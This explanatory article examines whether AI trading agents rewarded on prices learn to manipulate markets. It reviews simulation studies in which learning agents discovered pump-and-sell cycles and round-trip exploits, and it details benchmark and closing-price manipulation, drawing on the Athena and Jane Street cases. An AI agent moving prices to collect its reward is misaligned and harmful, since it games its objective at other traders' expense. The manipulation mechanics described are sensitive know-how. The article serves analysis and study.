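# What algorithmic market manipulation shows about AI agents rewarded in prices

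## What it means to be paid in a price

Market manipulation means moving a price in order to gain from the movement. Software places a large share of the orders in modern financial markets, and some of it learns a strategy by trial and error, from the profit or loss on its trades, rather than following one a programmer wrote. This raises the question of whether an agent rewarded only in prices will learn to manipulate them.

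An agent has a price-denominated goal when the quantity it maximises is a market price or something calculated from one, such as trading profit, the value of a portfolio or a settlement payment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) gives a very simple example, in an experiment with language models as traders. In each period the model is told what an asset will pay out, V, and submits an order Q, which is positive to buy and negative to sell. Another trader with the same information also submits an order, and uninformed traders send in random ones. A market maker, the dealer who takes the other side, sees only the sum of all the orders and sets the price P from it. The model's profit in each period is (V − P) × Q, and it is instructed to make the total as large as possible. Its reward therefore depends on a price that its own orders help to set. The prompt contains no instruction to move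 the price and no rule against doing so.

### Three ways to earn the same reward

Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at $10 and sells them a month later at $10.50. It may have predicted the rise. If it also runs the company's warehouses, it may have caused the rise by cutting their costs and making the company more valuable. Or it may have pushed the price up by buying until other traders took the rise as a sign of good news and bought its shares near the top. The reward is $500 in all three cases, because it is calculated from prices and quantities, regardless of why the price changed.

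Trades also reveal little about why prices move. Bouchaud (2009), in *Price Impact*, offers three explanations of why prices tend to rise after someone buys. The buyer may have forecast the rise. The purchase may have revealed private information, which led others to revise their valuations. Or the extra buying may have shifted the balance of orders without carrying any information. On the first two accounts, as the economist Joel Hasbrouck put it, orders "forecast" prices and do not "impact" them. All three produce the same correlation between buying and rising prices. Trading on electronic markets is also anonymous, so other traders cannot tell informed purchases from uninformed ones, and Bouchaud concludes that the two must on average have the same impact. A manipulator can exploit this by using orders that carry no information to move prices as informed orders would.

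To distinguish a forecaster from a manipulator, we could compare the agent's actual profit with what the same orders would have earned if they hadn't moved the price. A forecaster would have earned more, because it could have bought everything at the early price, while a manipulator would have made nothing or lost its trading costs. The reward doesn't include this comparison because it depends only on the profit the agent actually made.

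### A small order book

Most of the trading in question runs through an order book, a list, visible to other traders, of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use them. The invented order book below has three bids (offers to buy) and three offers to sell.

| Side | Price in dollars | Shares waiting |
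|---|---|---|
| Offer | 10.03 | 300 |
| Offer | 10.02 | 200 |
| Offer | 10.01 | 100 |
| Bid | 9.99 | 100 |
| Bid | 9.98 | 200 |
| Bid | 9.97 | 300 |

The highest bid is 9.99 and the lowest offer, called the ask, is 10.01. The gap between them is the spread, and their midpoint, 10.00, is the mid price, which is often used as the share's price. Each of the six entries is a limit order, which waits in the book at its stated price until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best available price.

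Now a market order arrives to buy 300 shares. It takes the 100 shares at 10.01, then the 200 at 10.02, for 3,005 dollars in all. With both offers gone, the ask rises to 10.03. The bid is still 9.99, so the mid price has risen to 10.01, even though nobody has learned anything about the company.

The example exaggerates a little. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, note that orders rarely sweep through several price levels, and that most impatient traders ask only for what is available at the best price. But clearing one level is enough to move the price. In their illustration, a purchase takes everything offered at $30.02, and because nothing is offered at $30.03, the ask jumps to $30.04. A limit order can shift the mid price without any trade. In the invented book, a new bid at 10.00 would raise it by half a cent. Limit orders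 also make up most of the activity. In the Pfizer shares they studied, new orders and cancellations account for roughly 97% of events in the book and trades for about 2%.

### Impact, round trips and benchmarks

Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause, and it has a temporary part and a permanent part. At the best offer, 300 shares would have cost 3,003 dollars, but the buyer paid 2 dollars more because the order was larger than the supply at that price. This is temporary impact, which *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020) defines as impact that worsens the price of the executed order but doesn't affect later orders. Whether the mid price stays at 10.01 depends on how other traders respond. If sellers post new offers at the old prices within seconds, the price falls back. If they suspect that the buyer knew something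 and keep their offers high, every later trade happens at the higher level, and the impact is permanent.

Bouchaud reports that real price impact fades with time and grows much more slowly than the size of the order. For single trades, it grows roughly as the volume raised to a power between 0.1 and 0.3. At a power of 0.2, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.6 times as far.

Moving the price costs most traders money, because their first purchase makes the second more expensive. This limits how much even an honest trader should buy. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a lone informed trader knows that an asset is worth V, and a market maker raises the price in proportion to the orders received. Other traders' random orders average out to zero, so the average price is P = λQ, where Q is the informed trader's order, λ (lambda) measures how strongly orders move the price, and both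 P and V are measured from the starting price. The trader's average profit is then (V − λQ) × Q. It is largest at Q = V/(2λ), when the order moves the price halfway to V, and the profit is V²/(4λ). The smaller λ is, the more the trader earns. So even an agent that trades only on its forecasts must learn how far its own orders move the price in order to limit their size, and a manipulator needs the same knowledge to move the price on purpose.

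A round trip is a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no holding, so any profit comes from the trading alone. The simplest round trip in the invented order book loses 10 dollars, because the agent buys the 300 shares for 3,005 dollars and receives 2,995 when it immediately sells them into the waiting bids. For a round trip to be profitable, the price must rise more while the agent buys than it falls while the agent sells.

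The same losing trip can be profitable if the agent also holds a contract that depends on the price. A benchmark is a published price, or an average of prices, that contracts use to decide who pays whom. Suppose the mid price at four o'clock is a benchmark, and the agent holds a contract that pays it 10,000 times that price. If its order for 300 shares arrives just before four, it raises the mid price by one cent, and the contract pays 100 dollars more. The agent can then lose 10 dollars on the shares and still make 90 dollars overall.

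### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it try actions and shift towards those that brought more reward. At each step the agent observes a state (for example, its holding, the time left and the current price), chooses an action such as buying, selling or waiting, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to try some that look unpromising to find out what they lead to. Because it aims for the most total reward over time, it can learn to accept a loss now, such as overpaying for a purchase that raises the price, for a larger gain later.

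Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate, Q, of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. (This Q has nothing to do with the order size above; both letters are standard.) After every step the agent corrects one entry in its table, by the rule that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(x,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(x,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(y,b)\right]$$

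Here x is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the immediate reward, and y is the state that followed. The letter b stands for any action available in y, so the "max" term is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience overrides the old estimate. The discount factor γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. Suppose the estimate for buying is 2, the purchase immediately costs the agent 5, and the best estimate in the next state is 20. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5 + 18), or 3.1. The estimate rose even though the purchase lost money, because of the price at which the agent expects to sell. The formula has no term for whether the purchase caused that price to rise or it rose independently.

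Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to the true values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, stores its estimates in a table, and acts in an environment whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Under those conditions, Q-learning in a market will find the strategy of moving the price if that is the most profitable strategy the agent can represent. The theorem doesn't settle whether this would also happen in a real market, where the order book has far too many states for a table, no trader can afford to try every action repeatedly, and other traders change their behaviour while the agent learns.

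### Recorded prices and responsive markets

Developers often train and test trading agents on recorded prices, a method called backtesting. In the crudest backtests, the price follows its recorded path whatever the agent does, and an order for 300,000 shares fills as easily as one for 300. An agent trained this way cannot learn to move prices, so all of its reward comes from predicting them.

Replaying the whole order book is better, but only until the next recorded message arrives. If the agent buys the 300 shares in the invented book, the offers at 10.01 and 10.02 do disappear. But the next message might be a new offer at 10.01, which a seller placed because the best offer at the time was 10.01. A live seller who saw the best offer at 10.03 would probably have asked for more. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) makes this objection to replay, and adds that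 the mismatch grows the more the agent trades. The environment in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) still replays historical books and leaves out the reaction of other participants.

Noble and colleagues warn that a simulator that ignores the effect of its user's orders on prices overstates profits and understates risk. This gives a forecaster false confidence. But the simulator also hides the opportunity for manipulation that exists in a live market, because replayed prices don't respond to the agent's orders. Good behavior in a backtest is therefore no evidence of how an agent would behave once its orders affect prices, especially if it keeps learning after release.

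The alternative is to simulate the other traders. *ABIDES* (2019), a market simulator built for AI research, filled a market with 100 background agents and then added one large buyer. The price rose, and rose further for larger orders, although the background agents kept pulling it back towards its historical level. An experimenter can also run the same simulated day with and without an agent's orders, a comparison that the reward leaves out. But whoever builds the simulator has to decide how the other traders react. Noble and colleagues fitted their simulator to two years of trading in four large American shares. They also added a feedback rule, so that each purchase in a run raises the price by less than the one before, and part of the rise fades afterwards. Other simulations rest on much looser guesses, and a manipulation that an agent discovers in one of them may depend on those guesses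 and not work in any actual market.

### Designed, learned and side-effect price-moving

US derivatives law traditionally defines manipulation as intentionally causing an artificial price, one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand, according to the Futures Industry Association's *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019). The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, extended its reach with its *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), which also covers reckless fraud, whether or not it causes an artificial price.

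Intent has to belong to somebody, and with algorithms it is often unclear to whom. Cases can be sorted by how the price-moving came about. It is designed when people planned it and used software to carry it out. It is learned when an algorithm reached the strategy by maximising its reward, without anyone having programmed or requested it. It is a side effect when trading moved the price although neither the people nor the algorithm stood to gain from the movement. The crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, included a side effect of this kind. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that high-frequency traders amplified the fall but did not trigger it.

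In some experiments, the manipulation is partly designed and partly learned. In 2016, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues built a reinforcement learner whose available actions included spoofing, the placing of orders with the intention of cancelling them. The agent learned when spoofing was profitable, but its designers had supplied the tactic. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) contrast this with their own agent, which could choose only how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps and did not know how its orders moved the price. After 500 practice runs, it had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything at the last, which earned a profit when the random noise in prices was moderate.

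The agent learned to profit by moving the price, but the set-up left it no other source of expected profit. The simulated price had no trend to forecast, there was no underlying business to improve, and the agent had to end with no shares. The experiment therefore shows that a learning algorithm can find such a strategy when no other is profitable, but not how often an agent would choose it in a market where prediction is also profitable.

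## Buying, pushing the price up and selling back

The agent that Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo trained made money by buying for 20 steps and selling everything at the last step. The difficulty is that if buying pushes the price up, selling should push it back down, so the manipulator should gain nothing and lose the costs of trading.

### Why the trade ought to defeat itself

Daniel Fischel and David Ross made this objection in 1991, in an article arguing that the law shouldn't prohibit manipulation. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) sets out Fischel and Ross's reasoning. The shares of large companies have close substitutes, so many holders will sell to an eager buyer at about the current price and buy something similar, and the price will barely move. If the price does move because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something, they will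 suspect the same when he sells, and the price will fall by as much as it rose. He also buys at the ask and sells at the bid, so on average he loses. Would-be manipulators will learn this by losing money, and will stop even if the law doesn't prohibit manipulation.

The claim that prices barely move is hard to maintain. Fox and colleagues reply that dealers in an anonymous market adjust their quotes after every order in case the trader knows something they don't. The claim that selling back undoes the gain is much stronger, but it assumes that prices respond equally to buying and selling. In their example, a manipulator buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days, raising the quotes by 10 cents each day. He then sells 1,000 a day for ten days, lowering the quotes by only 5 cents each day. He buys at an average of $10.55, sells at about $10.75, and makes about $2,000 on 10,000 shares. The price ends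 50 cents above where it began, without any news.

The manipulator needs to know in advance that his purchases will move the price more than his sales, and Fox and colleagues describe three situations in which he might. Before an earnings announcement, dealers fear that insiders are trading, so they move their quotes more sharply in response to trades than they will afterwards. Sometimes many traders have left stop-loss orders, which buy automatically once the price rises past a certain level, and the manipulator's purchases can trigger them. The order book may also contain unusually few offers but plenty of bids, so that purchases move the price a long way and sales do not.

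None of these is easy money. Before an announcement there may well be real insiders selling, in which case the manipulator buys a great many shares without moving the price much and still holds them when the bad news comes out. Stop-loss orders are mostly hidden, as are many offers, so he has to send small orders to find out what is there. (A trader with a contract that pays out on the price doesn't need an uneven response at all, because the contract can cover the loss on the shares.)

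### When impact is proportional to size

Huberman and Stanzl's *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004) models a trader who has no opinion about where a price is going but has carefully studied how it responds to trades. It defines a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit after costs. The definition doesn't require intent or deception, so a strategy can meet it without being manipulation in law.

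They then showed that, if prices respond to trades in the same way over time and such a trader can trade often enough, the trader has nothing to exploit only when the permanent part of the price impact is proportional to the size of the trade. An order for 400 shares must permanently move the price exactly four times as far as an order for 100.

Suppose that an order moves the price permanently and in proportion to its size, by one cent per 100 shares, and that each order trades halfway between the price before it and the price after it. A trader starts at $10.00 and buys 100 shares four times. The price rises to $10.04, and the average purchase costs $10.02. The trader then sells all 400 shares in one order, which lowers the price by four cents, back to $10.00. The shares sell for $10.02 on average, so the profit is zero, and any spread or fee turns it into a loss. Splitting the orders differently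 doesn't help, because the total price movement depends only on the total number of shares.

If impact instead grows with the square root of the order, 400 shares move the price by two cents. The four purchases of 100 shares go as before, but the sale of all 400 lowers the price only from $10.04 to $10.02, so the shares sell for $10.03 on average. The trader makes one cent a share, or $4. When impact grows less than proportionally with order size, a trader can therefore profit by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones, as long as trading costs are low enough. In this example, a cost of half a cent a share on each purchase and each sale would wipe out the profit.

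A trader can also exploit an asymmetry between buying and selling, and Huberman and Stanzl show why small trading costs don't prevent this in the long run. If a purchase raises the price slightly more than an equal sale lowers it, the trader can make *m* purchases followed by *m* sales. The gain grows with the square of *m*, while the cost, at a fixed amount per trade, grows only in proportion to *m*, so with enough trades the gain exceeds the cost. This assumes that the thousandth purchase moves the price exactly as much as the first.

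If the price response changes over time, proportional impact no longer rules out a profit from buying and selling back. In another of their examples, each unit bought or sold moves the price by 1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. A trader who buys *q* units in each of the first two periods and sells them all in the third expects a profit of *q*². The purchases raise the price but the sale doesn't lower it, which is the uneven response that Fox and colleagues had in mind.

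### Does concave impact make real markets exploitable?

Real impact, as Bouchaud reported, grows less than proportionally (economists call this concave), and for large orders it is often close to a square root. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) shows that markets with concave impact are not necessarily open to the small-pieces trick. In its model, the effect of each further share shrinks as the trader moves away from the starting position. The first 100 shares might raise the price by one cent, the next 100 by 0.4 cents, and all 400 by two cents, however the trader divides them. When the trader sells, the price retraces the same steps in reverse, so no round trip makes money on average, even though total impact is concave, as in the data.

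Donier and colleagues (2014), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, reach the same result in a different way. In their model, a trader who has bought heavily and then switches to selling pushes the price down much further than simpler models predict. They also say that any viable model of impact must rule out profitable round trips.

Concave impact is exploitable if every order moves the price permanently, by an amount that depends only on the order's size. It may not be exploitable if the response to a sale also depends on the trader's earlier purchases. Measurements of how far large orders move prices can't distinguish these cases, because a concave curve fits both.

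### A market with a profitable round trip

Tsaknaki and colleagues built their simulation on the exploitable account. The price after step *t* is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + f(v_t) + \sigma \xi_t, \qquad f(v) = \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}$$

Here *v* is the amount traded, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The function *f* is the permanent impact, θ (theta) sets its strength, and the exponent δ (delta) sets how quickly it grows with size. The last term is random noise, with volatility σ (sigma). The trader pays or receives the previous price plus a temporary impact, κv (kappa times *v*). Writing *q* for the holding after each step, the expected cash from a round trip of *T* steps works out as

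$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} f(v_t)\,q_t \;-\; \kappa \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2$$

The first sum is the profit from moving the price, since each shift in the price changes the value of the trader's remaining holdings. The second sum is the temporary cost. Volatility doesn't appear, because the noise averages out to zero.

When δ is 1, the permanent impact is proportional and the first sum equals θ/2 times the sum of the squared trades. The expected cash is (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared trades, so it is negative when κ exceeds θ/2. This matches a condition in Huberman and Stanzl that proportional permanent impact rules out manipulation if the price of each trade includes at least half of the permanent movement the trade causes. With the simulation's values, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, every round trip under proportional impact would lose money on average.

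But the simulation uses δ = 0.1, which is very far from proportional. A trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. To prove that this market allows manipulation, Tsaknaki and colleagues considered plans with just two speeds: buy α units a step for *n* steps, then sell everything at an even pace over the remaining *m* = *T* − *n* steps. The expected cash is then

$$A\,\alpha^{1+\delta} - B\,\alpha^2, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta n\left(n + 1 - (m-1)\,(n/m)^{\delta}\right), \qquad B = \kappa\, n T / m$$

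and the best speed is

$$\alpha^{*} = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)A}{2B}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

With 21 steps, the best plan is to buy for 18 and sell for 3. A is then about 0.01495 and B is 0.0378, so the trader buys 0.184 units in each buying step and sells 1.10 in each selling step. The price movement brings in 0.00232 on average and the temporary cost is 0.00127, leaving an expected profit of about 0.00104.

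Buying for 20 steps and selling once, the pattern the learning agent settled on, earns about half as much. The best buying speed falls to 0.070 units a step and the expected cash to 0.00051. The single large sale moves the price down very little, but the temporary cost grows with the square of the trade, so the trader does best with a smaller holding.

### Learning against fitting a model

The theory shows that the opportunity exists in this simulated market. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a learning agent would find it more easily than a trader who knows the form of the equations but has to estimate their parameters. The agent used two neural networks, one to choose the size of each trade from the current holding, the step and the price, and another to estimate the long-run reward of that choice. It trained for 500 episodes. The trader fitted θ, κ and δ to 500 or 5,000 simulated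 orders, each executed at a constant speed, then computed the best round trip from the estimates.

The fitting gave inaccurate estimates when prices were noisy. At the middle level of volatility, the true value of δ was 0.1, but the estimate was 0.79 from 500 orders and 0.48 from 5,000.

They tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations. The table gives the average cash in units of 0.0001. For the first three rows, the brackets give the p-value, the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. They re-estimated the fitted models 100 times, and for these models the brackets give the share of repetitions in which the average differed significantly from zero.

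| Strategy | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-speed plan, true values known | 13 (0.01) | 14 (0.07) | 32 (0.48) |
| Numerical optimum, true values known | 23 (0.02) | 25 (0.11) | 48 (0.58) |
| Learning agent | 5 (0.001) | 5 (0.01) | 11 (0.40) |
| Model fitted to 5,000 orders | 13 (36%) | 1 (5%) | −4,082 (33%) |
| Model fitted to 500 orders | −1,071 (54%) | −2,562 (34%) | −5,942 (46%) |

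Tsaknaki and colleagues write that at the middle volatility, the two-speed plan, the model fitted to 5,000 orders and the learning agent all made statistically significant profits. Their table supports this only for the learning agent. The two-speed plan's profit has a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fitted model's profit differed significantly from zero in 5% of repetitions, about what chance alone would produce.

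The agent's result was significant, but the agent didn't earn the most. It earned 5 and the two-speed plan earned 14, though the agent's results varied much less because it traded in smaller amounts. It clearly beat the model fitted to 500 orders at the two lower volatilities, but at the lowest volatility the model fitted to 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much.

No strategy made a significant profit at the highest of the three volatility levels, which is the one that matters most for real markets. It is based on the movements of Microsoft shares in April 2018, scaled to the time a large order typically takes. The other two levels are roughly a sixth and an eighth as high. The two-speed plan is still profitable on average at the highest level, but a trader would need to repeat it about 77,000 times before the average profit was two standard errors above zero.

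The agent may have learned the same strategy at all three volatility levels. The spread of its results, divided by the volatility, is between 2.55 and 2.58 in each case, which suggests that it held much the same positions. If so, the agent did learn the trade at high volatility, but its profit was too small to detect among the large random gains and losses.

### Did the agent discover manipulation?

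There is a problem with the reward. Buying *v* units at price *S* costs *Sv*, so this amount should count against the agent. The reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues print is

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

which credits the agent with the price of everything it buys. They use this formula to explain why the agent buys: the immediate reward is largest at *v* = *S*/(2κ), which is always positive. When they reversed the sign on the price term, so that it matched the actual flow of cash, the agent learned to sell for most of the episode instead.

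Selling first is just as profitable in this market, since a trader can push the price down and buy back at the lower price. An agent maximising its total cash would therefore have no reason to prefer one direction. The agent's direction flipped with the sign, which suggests that it was following the immediate reward for each trade. Because it had to finish with no holding, it then had to make a large trade the other way at the last step. In a market with such concave impact, steady small purchases followed by one large sale happen to make money. On this reading, the agent's reasons for trading in one direction had nothing to do with moving the price.

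The immediate reward can't be the whole explanation, however, because it favors much larger purchases than the agent seems to have made. At a price of 1, the formula favors buying 1,667 units, far above the agent's limit of 15. The spread of the agent's results implies that it bought only about 0.05 units a step, assuming equal purchases, which is close to the most profitable size for its pattern. Something in the training taught it to trade in small amounts, but the reward formula as printed doesn't show what. The experiment is good evidence that a learning agent can arrive at a profitable round trip, but much weaker evidence that it did so by discovering that its own trades move the price. Repeating the experiment with the correct cash flow as the reward, and with no forced sale, would be a much better test.

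### Traders who follow the rise

In that experiment, the uneven response was part of the price formula. An uneven response can also come from other traders, if they buy because the price is rising. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) is an early demonstration. Mizuta filled a simulated market with 900 ordinary traders, whose orders depended on a fixed fundamental value, recent price changes and chance. He then added one agent that acted 800 times and could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing each time.

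A genetic algorithm chose the 800 actions. It began with 10,000 random sequences, ran the market once with each, kept the 400 most profitable, and replaced many of the rest by combining pieces of those 400 and changing some actions at random. It did this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million runs of the market. Nobody supplied a trading strategy, and the score was the agent's profit. Mizuta valued any shares left at the end at the fundamental value, so the agent couldn't gain by inflating the price of shares it still held.

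In the winning sequence, the agent bought heavily at the start, and the price rose. It then bought much less, but the price kept rising because trend-following traders had seen the earlier rise and expected more. The agent sold into their demand at prices well above what it had paid. This is a fairly clear case of learned manipulation, since the agent's own buying started the trend that those traders followed.

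Mizuta also ran the search with prices fixed in advance, as in a backtest. The agent then mostly bought shares because they were cheaper than their fundamental value. It couldn't manipulate the price because its orders didn't move it. The same search, with the same score, led to manipulation only in the market where the agent's orders did move the price.

But the 15 million runs support only a narrow result. They all used the same random numbers, so the ordinary traders behaved the same way whenever the agent took the same actions. The algorithm was fitting one fixed list of actions to one particular set of traders. The list had no instructions for responding to anything unexpected, and it wasn't tested against different traders. Mizuta also ran the whole search only once, and argues that one success is enough to show that such learning is possible. That is fair, but it doesn't show how often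 a search would find manipulation, or whether the strategy would have worked with different random numbers.

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) used an evolutionary method to train a small neural network that could react to prices as they changed. It traded against 20,000 retail traders who tended to buy after a rise, and its only reward was its final return after 2,000 trading days. It made money in all 20 test runs, each with different random numbers, and returned 37.7% on average, or roughly 4% a year. It went through about nine cycles of buying, pushing the price up, selling and waiting, of about 222 days each.

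Two features of the simulated market helped the agent a good deal. The agent could wash trade, which means buying from and selling to itself, and the simulator raised the price when it did. Another rule made the crowd's response uneven by weakening it while the agent was selling. When Zhou and colleagues removed these features one at a time from the trained agent's market, the agent's average return stayed between 37% and 40%. So neither feature was essential by itself, although they didn't report removing both together.

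They attribute the cycles to square-root impact, and find that proportional impact eliminates them. This resembles Huberman and Stanzl's result, but the evidence comes from a simplified set of equations, and agents with slightly too little capital to sustain a cycle still made money. The timing is also odd, because permanent square-root impact rewards slow buying and fast selling, but the agent bought for about 26 days and sold over about 130. Some other feature of the market, perhaps the built-in pull of the price back towards its starting value, probably contributed to the profit.

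The retail traders also never learned, and bought into the ninth rise just as they had into the first. Mizuta's trend-followers didn't change their behavior either. In contrast, Fox and colleagues describe real traders who respond to a price rise by looking for news that would justify it, and sell if they find none. The more of these traders there are, and the faster they work, the less a manipulator can expect to sell near the top.

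## Moving a benchmark that other holdings are paid on

Unless prices respond unevenly to trades, a round trip loses money, but a contract that pays out on a benchmark can more than cover the loss. The more it costs to move the benchmark, the larger the contract has to be.

### When a losing trade pays

Suppose a trader holds *H* units of a contract, and each unit gains a dollar when the benchmark rises by a dollar. The trader's orders raise the benchmark by Δ*B* and lose *L* dollars in the market. The total gain is

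$$H\,\Delta B - L$$

With 10,000 units, a rise of $0.05 and a trading loss of $120, the contract brings in $500 and the trader comes out $380 ahead. The strategy breaks even at a holding of *L*/Δ*B*, here 120/0.05 = 2,400 units. Δ*B* includes only the movement the trader caused. If the benchmark would have risen by $0.03 anyway, the trader would have collected $300 of the $500 without trading, and the trades added $200 while losing $120.

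The trader can also choose how far to push the benchmark. A bigger push takes more shares at worse prices, so suppose the loss grows with the square of the push. Raising the benchmark by 10 cents then costs $480 and brings in $1,000, for a profit of $520. Raising it by 15 cents costs $1,080 and brings in $1,500, for a profit of only $420, so the best push is close to 10 cents. A trader with just 1,000 units would lose $70 on a five-cent push but make about $5 on a one-cent push. If small pushes cost almost nothing, manipulation can therefore be profitable with any holding, although in practice the spread and trading fees set a minimum.

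Zhang (2019) notes that the contracts settled on a benchmark often far exceed the trades used to calculate it, so a trader with a big contract position can move the benchmark by trading relatively little.

### Athena's last two seconds

The simplest documented case involves closing share prices on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange. According to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2014), the trading firm Athena Capital Research placed large numbers of aggressive orders in the last two seconds of almost every trading day for six months. The SEC called this its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm.

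Nasdaq sets its closing prices in an auction at four o'clock. If more people want to buy a share at the close than to sell it, Nasdaq publishes the gap, called the order imbalance, so that others can fill it. Athena would agree to sell at the closing price, whatever that turned out to be, and buy the shares it needed in the ordinary market beforehand. According to Katten's *Bridging the Week* (2014), Athena placed its orders after the first imbalance notice, which came ten minutes before the close. An algorithm code-named Gravy handled the buying or selling just before four.

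Suppose Athena has promised to sell 10,000 shares at the closing price. It buys 9,000 of them at $20.00 and leaves the last 1,000 for the final two seconds, when it pays $20.03 on average and lifts the closing price to $20.05. It then sells all 10,000 at $20.05 and makes $470. (These numbers are invented.) The 9,000 shares it already owns serve as the outside holding, since each gains five cents when Athena buys the last 1,000.

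The push could work because Athena dominated trading in the seconds before the close. Fox Business' *SEC Charges High-frequency Trading Firm For Orders At End Of The Day* (2014) reports that the firm accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected stocks in those seconds between June and December 2009. Athena paid a $1 million fine without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC, people built Gravy to move prices. ThinkAdvisor (2014) reports that Athena's internal emails called this effect "owning the game". The algorithm very quickly executed a plan that people had devised.

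### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

The case against Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, is much larger and still unresolved. It concerns Bank Nifty, an index of twelve Indian bank shares, and options on that index. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a stated price, so it gains value when the index rises. A put option gives the right to sell at a stated price, so it gains value when the index falls. The amount these options pay depends on the index's closing level on the day they expire.

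India's securities regulator, SEBI, set out its accusations in an interim order of 3 July 2025, which the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces in full. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, trading in Bank Nifty options was worth 353 times the trading in the twelve underlying shares, after SEBI converted the options into equivalent amounts of the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the biggest banks in the index. Most option traders were therefore relying on prices from a market in which they didn't trade.

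SEBI studied that day closely because it was Jane Street's most profitable in Bank Nifty options. The index opened more than 1,500 points down, at about 46,574, after HDFC Bank reported disappointing results. The table shows what Jane Street then did, in crores of rupees.

| | 9:15 to 11:47 | 11:49 to 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares | bought 1,852 | sold 1,859 |
| Futures on bank shares | bought 2,518 | sold 3,513 |
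| Bank Nifty futures | – | sold 429 |
| Bank Nifty options | added 32,115 of exposure to a fall | closed some, held the rest to expiry |

SEBI's theory is that the morning purchases propped up the index, which made puts cheap and calls expensive. Jane Street bought the puts and sold the calls. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures (agreements to buy or sell later at a price fixed now), the index fell, and the options paid off. Jane Street gained if the index was too high when it took on the options and had returned to a normal level by the close, so unlike Athena, it didn't need to distort the price at which its contracts settled.

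The first eight minutes show how this could work. Jane Street bought 572 crore rupees of shares and futures in the six biggest banks, while using options to add 8,751 crore rupees of exposure to a fall in the index. The index rose by about 600 points. The price of a put giving the right to sell the index at 47,200 fell from about 500 rupees at the open to 200. Just before the close, the put was worth 1,135 rupees.

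Jane Street made 734.93 crore on Bank Nifty options that day. The quantities and values in SEBI's tables imply that it lost roughly 60 crore on the shares and stock futures it bought and resold. If we treat the options added in the morning as a plain bet against the index, a fall of 0.19%, or about 90 points, would have covered that loss. The index fell by more than 1,100 points between 9:22 and the close, so Jane Street's purchases could have paid for themselves even if they accounted for less than a tenth of that fall.

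### How far did Jane Street move the index?

To measure the push, SEBI took the price of each Jane Street trade, subtracted the price of the trade before it, and added up the differences. By this method, Jane Street contributed +1,652.85 rupees to ICICI Bank's share price in the morning and everyone else contributed −1,659.30. The share was trading at about 990 rupees and fell by 6.45. Jane Street's contribution to the index as a whole was +49,048 points, more than the index's entire value.

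These totals can't be the amount by which Jane Street raised prices. Suppose a share has a bid of $9.99 and an ask of $10.01. Each time someone sells at the bid and Jane Street then buys at the ask, SEBI's method counts a two-cent rise for Jane Street and a two-cent fall for the next seller. After a thousand rounds, Jane Street's contribution is $20 on a $10 share, even though the quotes haven't moved. The method shows that Jane Street kept buying at the ask, but not where the index would have been without its orders.

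Other traders also appear to have caused some of the rise. About 240 of the 600 points came in the first minute, and by SEBI's own measure other traders accounted for nearly all of HDFC Bank's rise in that minute.

The quantities are better evidence. In the morning Jane Street made up between 15% and 25% of trading value in nearly all the bank shares, and it was by far the largest net buyer. Buying on that scale very probably raised prices somewhat. Meanwhile, its option bet against the index grew by 7.3 times what it spent on shares and futures. SEBI's order itself describes an innocent reason to hold both positions. If options imply a higher index level than the shares do, a trader can buy the shares, sell the index through options and keep the difference. But the two sides of that trade should be about the same size. A firm might hedge only part of its risk, but it is harder to see why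 it would then sell the whole hedge in the afternoon while it still held options.

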